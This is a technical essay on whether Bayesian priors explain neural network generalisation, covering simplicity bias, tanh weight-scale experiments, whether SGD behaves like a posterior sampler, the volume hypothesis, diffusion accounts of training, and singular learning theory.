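The counts fit an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on $f$. In the theory, the complexity of a string of symbols is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it.

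The bound follows from a coding argument. If the rule that turns weights into functions is easy to describe, a program can compute each function's probability and give more probable functions shorter codes. A function with probability $P(f)$ then gets a code of about $\log_2 (1/P(f))$ bits. Its shortest description can't be much longer than that, so a function with no short description can't have a high probability.

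An upper bound does not show that a network favours simple functions, since a uniform prior also satisfies it. It also does not guarantee that every simple function is common. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function of five inputs whose outputs, written in order, repeat the pattern 1001 eight times. This function has a very short description but never appeared in 10<sup>8</sup> draws.

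No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so these studies use a substitute. They write the function's 128 outputs as a string, ordering the inputs as binary numbers, and split the string into patterns with a version of the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. They then average the number of patterns over reading the string forwards and backwards, and multiply by $\log_2 128 = 7$ to get the complexity. The two constant functions get a complexity of 7 by definition. The alternating string 0101… splits into 0, 1 and a long repeat of what came before, so its complexity is 21. The measure is less accurate at the top of the scale, where some random strings score as high as 179 although 128 bits are enough to write any of them out in full.

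### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks that favour simple functions also predict well, but this does not show that the simplicity bias causes the good predictions. Testing this requires changing the bias and measuring how well the network then predicts. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the 2023 work.

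The networks used the tanh activation, which squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. When the weights are small, tanh is almost a straight line and similar inputs give similar outputs. Large weights push most neurons close to −1 or 1, and each layer then magnifies small differences between inputs. In this regime, which physicists call chaotic, the outputs for two similar inputs are almost unrelated after many layers.

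The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons, with weights drawn from a Gaussian whose standard deviation, the weight scale $\sigma_w$, ranged from 1 to 8. The experimenters estimated the prior over functions from 10<sup>8</sup> draws for each setting. At $\sigma_w=1$ the prior was very close to that of a ReLU network. As $\sigma_w$ grew, the preference for simple functions weakened, whereas in ReLU networks it barely changed.

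They then trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training label was correct, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w=8$ had a much higher generalisation error than those with $\sigma_w=1$. On very complex targets, both did badly. The $\sigma_w=1$ networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ networks usually learned more complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training labels did no better than guessing.

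The weight distribution can therefore ruin generalisation without changing which functions a network can express. In the 2023 version, Mingard and colleagues also derive the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide tanh network's prior over functions becomes exactly uniform as the network gets deeper and its weight scale grows without limit. By the no-free-lunch theorem, nothing can be learned under a uniform prior.

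### Why a slightly weaker bias does so much damage

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at $\sigma_w=8$, each of the simplest functions is about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. The network still overfits because there are so many complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each of them has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, then together they have probability

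$$P(K)\propto 2^{K}\cdot 2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}$$

When $a=1$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. When $a=0.9$, a single function with $K=120$ is still about $10^{27}$ times less probable than one with $K=20$, but the functions with $K=120$ are together about 1,000 times as probable as those with $K=20$. The measurements show this pattern, with $P(K)$ nearly flat at $\sigma_w=1$ and rising steeply towards complex functions at $\sigma_w=8$.

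A rough calculation shows how the amount of training data needed depends on $a$. Suppose the target has complexity 30, the maximum complexity is 128, and every wrong function matches each training label with probability one half. The target becomes as probable as all the other functions that fit the data combined after about 37 labels if $a=1$, 44 if $a=0.9$, 53 if $a=0.8$ and 81 if $a=0.5$. Real functions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows why a modest change in $a$ can decide whether 64 labels are enough.

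In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a cap. With 100 training labels, raising the cap above the target's complexity made little difference to the $\sigma_w=1$ networks, which rarely produced functions more complex than the target. The uniform learner's error grew in proportion to the cap.

### Predicting what trained networks find

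If the prior over functions explains these results, it should also predict which functions the trained networks find. To make such a prediction, Mingard and colleagues combined the measured prior with the all-or-nothing 0–1 likelihood. Averaged over random training sets of size $n$, a function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs has a likelihood of about $(1-\epsilon(f))^n$. They grouped the functions by complexity and used

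$$P(K\mid D)\propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon)^n\big\rangle_5$$

where the brackets mean an average over the five functions at complexity $K$ with the fewest errors.

They compared this prediction with the complexities of the functions learned by 1,000 trained networks. The prediction reproduced the main trends for simple, intermediate and complex targets, for several training-set sizes, and for both $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

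The formula contains no information about gradient descent, yet it predicts that the $\sigma_w=8$ networks will find overly complex functions. Its agreement with the experiment is therefore some evidence against the worry that these networks failed because larger initial weights change how gradient descent moves. How far this applies to other networks is disputed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that gradient descent generalised better than random sampling of weights, though its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

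Making a prediction with the formula also requires knowing the whole target function, because $\epsilon(f)$ counts errors on all 128 inputs, including the 64 that the network never saw. The experiment tests whether the prior and the target together account for what networks learn, but it does not provide a way to tell from training data alone whether a new target is simple enough.

The approximations are also fairly crude. The expression $(1-\epsilon)^n$ treats the training inputs as independent draws, so a function that is wrong on 13 of the 128 inputs would match all 64 training labels with probability 0.001. If the 64 inputs are all different, the exact probability is about 0.00006. The mismatch is smaller for functions that are nearly correct, which count most in the formula.

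The all-or-nothing likelihood has no noise level. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that it does not give exactly the posterior that trained networks might approximate, since the networks often reach a very low loss as well as zero training error. They obtained similar results with squared-error loss, using a Gaussian likelihood whose variance is typically very small. Neither calculation shows what happens when a modeller assumes substantial noise.

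### From Boolean functions to images

Nobody can list all the functions a network might compute on images, so the evidence there is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10, stopping when the networks fit every training label. On both datasets, larger weight scales and more layers led to worse generalisation.

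To measure the prior, they drew 20,000 random networks and recorded how many of 1,000 MNIST images lay close to a boundary between classes. Functions with many images near a boundary were far more probable at larger weight scales. When they replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the networks with a strong simplicity bias lost much of their advantage.

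These results resemble the Boolean ones, but the systems were too large for the experimenters to calculate the likelihoods, so they could not repeat the comparison between predicted and learned functions. That comparison is the best evidence in the Boolean study. They also say that their account concerns why large networks generalise at all, and does not settle what makes one good network better than another. Training may contribute useful biases, particularly by changing the features that a network uses.

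### What happens as networks get wider

Whether a network can change its features depends on another property of the weight distribution, namely how the variance of the weights shrinks as layers get wider. Take a network with one hidden layer of $M$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,\phi(v_i\cdot x)$$

Here $v_i$ are the input weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight and $\phi$ is the activation function. If all the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of the output is a sum of $M$ equal terms. Giving each output weight a variance of $1/M$ keeps that sum at a moderate size however wide the layer is. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any fixed set of inputs then approach a joint Gaussian distribution, so the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process with covariance

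$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_v\big[\phi(v\cdot x)\,\phi(v\cdot x')\big]$$

This covariance, called the kernel, determines how strongly a label at $x$ affects the prediction at $x'$. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that the posterior mean and variance have exact formulas when the likelihood is Gaussian. The drawback is that the architecture and the weight distribution fix the kernel before any data arrive. According to *Beyond NNGP* (2026), Bayesian inference in this limit reduces to regression with a predetermined kernel, and feature learning disappears.

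Under mean-field scaling, the output weights have variance $1/M^2$ instead, so random outputs shrink towards zero as the layer widens. With 10,000 neurons and activations of typical size 1, the standard deviation of the output is 0.01, so a label of 1 lies 100 standard deviations from the prior mean. Fitting it with random features carries a penalty of about 5,000 units of log-probability. The posterior can reduce that penalty by concentrating on input weights that make the neurons respond to whatever predicts the label, so the network learns features. Under the Gaussian-process scaling, the same label is only one standard deviation away and the penalty is half a unit, which is far too small to reorganise 10,000 neurons.

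The noise level has to change with the prior. With $\sigma=1$, missing a label by 1 lowers the log-probability by only half a unit, so a posterior under mean-field scaling would not fit the label. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, therefore divide the temperature by the width. They also reduce the prior variance of the output weights as the training set grows, because those weights would otherwise become large under the posterior and undo the scaling. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prior is simply measured. A prior that depends on the number of training examples does not come from an initialisation fixed in advance, and here the theorists set the prior and the temperature together to get a network that learns features.

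Stronger feature learning can leave a network's average prediction unchanged. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that networks with a linear activation learned strong features under mean-field scaling but had the same average prediction as the Gaussian process. The networks had lower error on MNIST digits only because individual draws from the posterior varied less.

Measuring $P(f)$ for labellings, as the Boolean study did, cannot distinguish the Gaussian-process scaling from the mean-field scaling if the output has no bias term. The two scalings differ only by a positive factor on the output weights, which never changes the sign of the output, so at any finite width they give exactly the same prior over labellings. With an all-or-nothing likelihood, they also give the same posterior over labellings. Under squared-error loss, however, networks with the mean-field scaling learn features, while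 those with the Gaussian-process scaling hardly do.

Networks used in practice have a finite width, so the Gaussian process describes them only approximately. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the prior of a finite network is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. The variance among these kernels is inversely proportional to the width. When the kernels vary more, the posterior adapts more strongly to the data because it can favour kernels from a wider range.

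The form of this adaptation depends on the architecture. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes results by Aiudi and colleagues, who found that the effect of training a fully connected network can be captured by multiplying the whole kernel by a single number. In a convolutional network, training can strengthen or weaken the correlations between particular patches of an image. A finite convolutional network can outperform its infinite-width counterpart, so the infinite network's prior is a poor guide to what the finite one can learn.

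### What someone still has to choose

Measuring the prior answers much of the objection that it is arbitrary, at least for classification with ReLU networks, where a moderate error in the weight scale hardly matters. Such an error matters a great deal with tanh networks, although Mingard and colleagues point out that people do not typically train networks with the large weight scales involved. Part of the reason is that such networks work badly. Experience with real data has therefore already influenced which priors engineers commonly use, which may be one reason those priors suit the data.

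The claim that networks favour simple functions depends on a measure of complexity, which the theorist must choose, although $P(f)$ can be estimated without one. A convoluted ordering of the 128 inputs would change the Lempel–Ziv scores, though Mingard and colleagues reply that a fair measure would then have to count the bits needed to describe the ordering. They also tried two other measures, the balance of zeros and ones in the outputs and the length of the shortest logical formula they could find. Both again put the $\sigma_w=8$ prior much closer to random functions than the $\sigma_w=1$ prior. This is good evidence for the Boolean system, but they knew of no such comparison for MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the measure they used, closeness to class boundaries, is only a rough estimate of complexity.

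The kind of data matters most for the circularity charge. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the simplicity bias largely to ReLU and let an algorithm learn new activation functions for particular tasks. On image tasks, the best ones it found were nearly identical to ReLU and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. On tabular data, regression problems and small algorithmic tasks, activations that made complex functions more probable did better. They also helped where a network tends to rely on a superficial cue that fails on new data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues for distinguishing even among image tasks, rather than concluding that the bias helps with all of them.

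Pakman and colleagues make a similar point about explanations in which functions that generalise well take up most of the weight space. Which functions generalise well depends on the data the network is later given, so measuring the weight space alone cannot identify them. The parity function can be defined in one sentence, as whether the number of ones in the input is even, but Mingard and colleagues found that a trained network can do worse than guessing on it.

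## Whether trained networks behave like samples from the posterior

Measuring the prior from the initial weights answers the objection that it is arbitrary, but only if gradient descent reaches each function about as often as the corresponding posterior would. If it does not, the measured prior describes untrained networks, and the training method is part of the reason trained networks generalise.

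### Counting the functions that training finds

The claim that the two frequencies nearly match comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard and colleagues estimated both for the same networks. They treated a function as a labelling of a small test set, usually 100 examples, and considered only functions that fit every training label.

To estimate how often training finds each function, they drew initial weights from a truncated Gaussian and trained until the first epoch (pass through the data) in which the network classified every training example correctly. They then recorded the labels the network gave to the test examples. They typically repeated this between 10,000 and a million times, discarding runs that never fitted the training data.

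Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so the study could not estimate the posterior by drawing weights until some fit. It used the network's infinite-width Gaussian process instead. Squared-error loss also required a noise level, which the study set to $\sigma^2=0.002$ to imitate the small loss that SGD reaches. This is a standard deviation of about 0.045, with labels coded as −1 and 1.

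For cross-entropy loss, they used the 0–1 likelihood and the expectation propagation approximation, which tends to underestimate the probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied the estimates by a constant, which was 3.59 for the digits but 115,000 for a text task. The cross-entropy results are therefore better evidence for how functions rank by probability than for the probabilities themselves.

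The tasks all had two classes. The data included odd and even MNIST digits, two groups of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST images, positive and negative film reviews from IMDb, and radar signals from the ionosphere. The networks were fully connected, convolutional, or LSTMs, which process text one word at a time.

The agreement was closest for a fully connected network on the digits. After a million training runs and a million posterior draws, 913 functions had turned up in both samples. The two probabilities of a function typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of only about 10<sup>−30</sup>. Mingard and colleagues report the following results for squared-error loss:

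| Task | Test error, trained networks | Test error, posterior draws | Training runs ending at a shared function | Posterior draws giving a shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The film-review figures come from only 2,200 training runs, which may have missed many functions that training can find. On the ionosphere data, the posterior spreads over many functions that training did not find.

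Mingard and colleagues explain the match by comparing two volumes of weight space. The posterior probability of a function depends on the volume of weights that compute it. How often training finds the function depends on the volume of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If the first volume varies by dozens of orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it, because training is more likely to reach a much larger region. This argument is heuristic, and it suggests that the match should weaken when different functions have more similar volumes.

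### Where the match breaks down

The last row of the table shows such a failure. Randomising a fifth of the training labels weakened the posterior's bias towards functions with few errors. Training still found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but three-quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. The trained networks also made more than twice as many test errors. They had fitted the wrong labels in ways that have low posterior probability, so in this case the posterior does not explain how the networks generalise.

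Even with clean labels, the choice of optimiser affects test error. Mingard and colleagues trained the fully connected network on the digits with four variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the test error was 1.02 per cent for RMSprop, 1.23 for Adadelta, 2.20 for Adam and 2.63 for Adagrad. The posterior was the same in all four cases, so it cannot explain the differences.

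Batch size had a similar effect. Adam's error rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 to 2.67 per cent with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at the larger size reduced it to 2.14 per cent. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead gave lower errors. Training for another 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data reduced Adam's error from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent, and made the frequencies of the functions it found scatter less around those predicted from the posterior.

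Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because they are small compared with the range of posterior probabilities. All four optimisers had error rates far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the worst still made 2.6 times as many errors as the best.

The match also depends on the amount of training data. With squared-error loss, Adagrad's error on the digits was 2.68 per cent after 1,000 training images, and the posterior's was 5.29 per cent. After 10,000 images, the errors were 1.14 and 1.61 per cent. With 1,000 images, only about 40 per cent of Adagrad's runs produced functions that also appeared among the posterior draws. So training contributed most to generalisation when data were scarce, which is also when a prior should matter most.

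### Random networks that fit the data

Other researchers study random weights without the Gaussian-process approximation. They test the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose define this as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces.

Earlier experiments seemed to contradict one another. In some, researchers sampled weights at random until a network fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised poorly. In others, they estimated the volumes with methods from molecular dynamics, and the results supported the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments had used training sets of different sizes, and studied sizes in between. They used Replica Exchange Wang–Landau, a sampling algorithm from physics that estimates how much of weight space has each combination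 of training and test accuracy. They found that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks with more data, which could reconcile the two sets of results. This finding also agrees with the Adagrad figures, although Pakman and colleagues used binary networks, unlike Mingard and colleagues.

The shape of the network matters too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until they fit the data. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner represents a matrix as a product of other matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these factors get wider, and that gradient descent then does better. Guess and check generalises better as the number of factors grows.

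The limiting case shows why width can hurt generalisation. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and the learner multiplies two very wide random matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Each entry of the product is then a sum of many independent terms, and the entries become almost independent. The known entries therefore reveal almost nothing about the missing ones, and a random product that fits the known entries predicts the rest no better than a guess. If the learner instead multiplies many random matrices of moderate width, a few directions come to dominate the product and its entries are strongly related.

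Volume helps to explain why ordinary training avoids some bad solutions. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set can produce a "poisoned" network, whose weights fit the original data but generalise badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that if such weights occupy a much smaller region than good ones, the volume hypothesis can explain why training on the original data alone never reaches them. It also acknowledges that gradient descent has further biases that favour generalisation. Training could therefore still depart from the posterior in other ways, even if good solutions occupy more volume than poisoned ones.

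### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, take a different approach and derive a relation to the posterior from the way SGD moves. They compare the weights late in training to a particle diffusing through a porous medium, in which the pores are regions of low loss. The argument has five steps:

1. In ordinary diffusion, a particle's distance $R$ from its starting point grows as the square root of time. The weights of a network late in training spread more slowly, with $R(t)\sim t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}$ and $d_{\text{walk}}>2$.
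2. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes the volume of low-loss weights nearby. The spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of that volume, which grows as $t^{d_s/2}$. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives $d_{\text{walk}}=2\lambda/d_s$.
3. The time needed to travel a distance $\xi$ is proportional to $\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}$. A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by a time, so at this scale it is $\kappa_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$.
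4. Suppose that $\lambda$ is roughly constant within a region and that the distribution of weights there has stopped changing. The noise in SGD then balances the downhill pull of the loss, and the distribution is $p_s(w)\propto e^{-\gamma L(w)/\kappa_\xi}$, where $L$ is the average loss per training example and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull.
5. If $L$ is the negative log-likelihood per example, then $p(D\mid w)=e^{-nL(w)}$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives

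$$p_s(w)\propto p(D\mid w)^{1/T},\qquad T=n\,\kappa_\xi$$

The final formula is a tempered likelihood with no prior, and its temperature depends on how easily SGD can move through the region. To recover the ordinary posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker raise $p_s$ to the power $T$ and multiply by a prior. The derivation works equally well with any prior, so it does not show that training selects a particular one.

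The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, and weights close to a point where the loss is flat. It also assumes that a single number can describe the noise in every direction, which is harder to accept than the others. For the loss $\tfrac12(w_1^2+100w_2^2)$ with a flat prior, the posterior variance of $w_1$ is 100 times that of $w_2$. SGD would reproduce this ratio if its noise were equally strong in both directions. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the curvature of the loss, which makes it 100 times stronger along $w_2$. The two variances then become equal, and the posterior could match them only with a temperature 100 times higher for $w_2$ than for $w_1$.

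The justification for using the single number is a proof that its error vanishes as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows. But the noise vanishes at the same rate, so the proof does not show that the error becomes small relative to the noise.

The distribution of the weights may also never stop changing. They show that it keeps spreading if nothing confines the weights and the distance travelled includes even a small component that grows in proportion to time. The published abstract therefore limits the result to ordinary SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists". Adaptive optimisers such as Adam need a more general theory.

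### How well the tests support the diffusion account

Hennick and De Baerdemacker studied how the weights move during training in fully connected networks on MNIST, and in larger vision and language models. For three small language models, a power law in time accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the distance travelled. This supports the claim that the weights spread slowly, but hardly tests the role of $\lambda$. They calculate $d_s$ by multiplying the fitted slope of $\log R$ against $\log t$ by $2\lambda$, so the fit would be equally good for any fixed value of $\lambda$. For the same reason, their prediction that $d_s\le\lambda$ means only that the slope is at most one half.

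They compared SGD with the posterior directly only on a toy task, separating two interlocking crescents of points. They trained a small network on 512 points 500 times, each from a different random starting position, and sampled the posterior with SGLD, a noisy version of gradient descent. When they grouped the solutions into clusters, one cluster held a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior samples. Correcting for accessibility with $\xi=0.5$ removed almost all of the difference.

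This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose $\xi$ by checking which values made the theoretical distribution resemble the solutions SGD had found. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest $\lambda$, so the test provides little evidence about regions SGD never reached.

The choice of $\xi$ even affects the direction of the correction. When $d_s=10$, raising $\lambda$ from 15 to 20 halves the diffusion coefficient from 0.5 to 0.25 if $\xi=2$, but doubles it from 2 to 4 if $\xi=0.5$. The temperature changes by the same factor. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the formula as a scaling law rather than an exact relation, and suggest a scale large enough to average out local fluctuations but small enough to preserve larger changes. Different values of $\xi$ can meet these criteria and give different temperatures.

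### Which prior and which temperature

For the digits with clean labels, the distribution of initial weights is a good approximate prior, and the matching likelihood allows almost no noise. Temperature and noise level enter the Gaussian likelihood only through the product $T\sigma^2$, which Mingard and colleagues set to 0.002. A modeller who believes the label noise has variance 0.1 would need a very cold posterior, with $T=0.02$, to match theirs. Training therefore gives some reason to prefer a small $T\sigma^2$ but does not determine $T$ and $\sigma^2$ separately.

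The initial distribution is a natural prior for these networks because training stopped soon after it had fitted the data. In the diffusion account, training continues until the distribution of the weights within a region no longer depends on where they started in it, so the initial distribution can affect only which region a run enters. Weight decay would supply a prior within the region, because its penalty becomes a Gaussian factor in $p_s$. Anyone who treats training as Bayesian inference therefore has to decide whether the prior comes from the initial weights or from the penalty, and the answer may depend on how long training lasts.

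Theorists have less freedom to choose the prior than the original objection suggested, at least where researchers have counted functions. Once the engineer has fixed the architecture and the initial weights, a theorist cannot choose a very different prior over functions and still reproduce the 913 shared functions at roughly the right frequencies. But such counting works only for small problems, because each function becomes much rarer as the test set grows. If a function turns up once in 1,000 runs on 100 test images, a comparable function on 200 images will turn up about once in a million.

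The remaining freedom in choosing the prior and temperature is large enough to hide real differences between training methods. A theorist could match the different error rates of RMSprop and Adagrad by giving them different temperatures or priors, but posteriors fitted to those error rates do not explain them.

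## What more data removes and what it leaves to the prior

Statisticians often answer complaints about the choice of prior by saying that it matters little once there is enough data. As two people with different priors see more of the same data, their posteriors move together, and the prior "washes out". This is a theorem for many textbook models, but only part of it carries over to neural networks.

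### When the data determine every weight

Suppose the one-weight network $f(x)=sx$ is fitted to $n$ labels that average 1, with every input equal to 1 and a noise variance of 1. If the prior on $s$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$, the posterior mean is $n/(n+1/\alpha^2)$. After ten labels, the estimate is 0.91 if $\alpha^2=1$ and 0.99 if $\alpha^2=9$. After 1,000 labels, the two estimates differ by less than 0.001.

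In the example with the functions $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, priors A and B differ by a factor of 49 in the odds of $x$ against $x^2$. This is a difference of 3.9 nats in log-odds, where one nat is a factor of $e$, or about 2.72. The difference stays fixed as labels accumulate, while the evidence keeps growing at a rate that depends on the noise level. With $\sigma=1$, every label of 4 at $x=2$ adds 2 nats in favour of $x^2$, so two such labels make up the difference between the priors. With $\sigma=2$, each label adds half a nat, so it takes eight.

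The general result, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out for mathematicians, needs two conditions. Different weights must give different predictions, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction around the best weights $w_0$. Write $L_n(w)$ for the average negative log-likelihood on the $n$ training examples and $d$ for the number of weights. The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, is then

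$$F_n=-\log p(D)=nL_n(w_0)+\frac d2\log n+O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The posterior shrinks into a ball around $w_0$ with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The volume of this ball is proportional to $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that volume gives the second term. The prior contributes $-\log p(w_0)$, which does not grow, so its share of the total shrinks.

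Neural networks meet neither condition. In the AXRP interview, Murfet gives the simplest reason, which is that scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. This is harmless by itself because every prediction stays the same. Problems arise when different weight settings agree on the training inputs but disagree on other inputs.

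### Two weights that the data never separate

Consider a model with two inputs and two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Every training input is (1, 1) and every label is 1, so any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit perfectly. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variances $\alpha_1^2$ and $\alpha_2^2$, then as $n$ grows

$$\mathbb E[w_1\mid D]\;\to\;\frac{\alpha_1^2}{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2}$$

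The prediction at the input (1, 0) is $w_1$. It is 0.5 if the two prior variances are equal and 0.9 if they are in the ratio 9 to 1. A million more copies of the same observation would not bring these two predictions closer. At (1, 1) both priors give the prediction 1.

The Bayesian learner's uncertainty doesn't go away either. The posterior standard deviation of $w_1$ stays at about 0.71 with prior variances of 1 and 1, and at about 0.95 with prior variances of 9 and 1. A user can therefore tell from the whole predictive distribution, but not from a single trained network, that the data have not resolved the uncertainty.

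Gradient descent on the squared error can give a different distribution of weights from the posterior here. Every training input is (1, 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves $w_1-w_2$ at its initial value. If the initial weights come from the prior with equal variances, the trained weights have exactly the posterior distribution in the limit of many labels. If they come from the prior with variances of 9 and 1, the trained $w_1$ still averages 0.5, while the posterior mean is 0.9. So even in a linear model, using the distribution of initial weights as the prior can wrongly predict the trained weights.

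None of this affects generalisation error as long as new data come from the same source, because every test input is then (1, 1) too. Suppose instead that one input in 10,000 is (1, 0). A training set of 1,000 examples has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains none and the true $w_1$ is 0.9, the learner with equal variances has a squared error of 0.16 on such inputs, but this adds only 0.000016 to its average error. With much more data, many (1, 0) inputs appear, so the data determine both weights and the prior has little influence.

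In real image data, every new image differs from all the training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. A linear model with one weight per number, trained on 1,000 images, has at least 2,072 independent directions in which its weights can move without changing any training prediction. Moving the weights in those directions generally changes the predictions for new images from the same source, so the prior affects ordinary test error. Adding enough images removes this freedom from the linear model. A network with 1.6 million weights trained on 50,000 images is not linear, but it has far more room for such freedom.

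Levine describes a similar failure in a video game. During training, the coin an agent was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Longer training on the same levels could not have helped, because "move right" and "go to the coin" were the same policy on all of them. Levine proposes studying a one-dimensional version in which a small share of the training levels have a randomly placed coin. He reports that the input encoding determines which rule the agent learns if its policy is linear. The question is open for ordinary finite networks, even those only two neurons wide.

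### Watanabe's theorems

Singular learning theory handles models in which the best weights form a line, a surface or several surfaces that cross. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, defines the learning coefficient for such models through a zeta function:

$$\zeta(z)=\int\big(L(w)-L_0\big)^z\,p(w)\,dw$$

Here $L(w)$ is the expected loss on new data and $L_0$ is its minimum. The formula makes sense when $z$ is positive. When the function is extended to negative $z$, it becomes infinite at certain points, called poles. The pole closest to zero is at $-\lambda$, and its order, which measures how sharply the function grows near that pole, is the multiplicity $m$.

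The definition by volume is equivalent. With $\mathrm{Prob}(\varepsilon)$ for the prior probability of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, it reads

$$\lambda=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\log \mathrm{Prob}(\varepsilon)}{\log\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and $L(w)-L_0=w^2$. The zeta function is $1/(2z+1)$, which has a pole at $z=-1/2$. The loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum when $|w|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, which has prior probability $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Both definitions give $\lambda=1/2$.

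The two main theorems concern the free energy and the expected loss $G_n$ of the Bayesian prediction on new data:

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

$$\mathbb E[G_n]-L_0=\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

On average, the Bayesian prediction's loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy when that example joins the training set. Adding one example raises the $\lambda\log n$ term in the free energy by about $\lambda/n$, so the excess loss averages about $\lambda/n$ over training sets. Watanabe shows that the excess loss for a particular training set can differ from this average by an amount that also shrinks like $1/n$.

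The theorems require the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, and the log-likelihood to have limited fluctuations near the best weights. Levine's version also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data source exactly. Watanabe's version instead assumes that all the best weights give the same distribution for the data. The model with $w_1+w_2=1$ satisfies this condition if every input is (1, 1).

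### When the prior does not change λ

If the prior density is positive and finite at all the best weights, $\lambda$ does not depend on which such prior the modeller picks. Suppose one prior has a density 1,000 times lower than another near the best weights. Then $\mathrm{Prob}(\varepsilon)$ is also 1,000 times lower, which changes its logarithm by a constant, while $\log\varepsilon$ grows in magnitude without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The difference in the ratio that defines $\lambda$ therefore falls to zero in the limit, but slowly. It is 0.5 at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and still 0.05 at $\varepsilon=10^{-60}$.

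If the prior is Gaussian, or has any other density that is positive and finite at the best weights, the data source and the parameter-function map determine $\lambda$, even though the prior appears in its definition. This qualifies Foré's reply to Skalse, which listed the prior among the things that determine $\lambda$.

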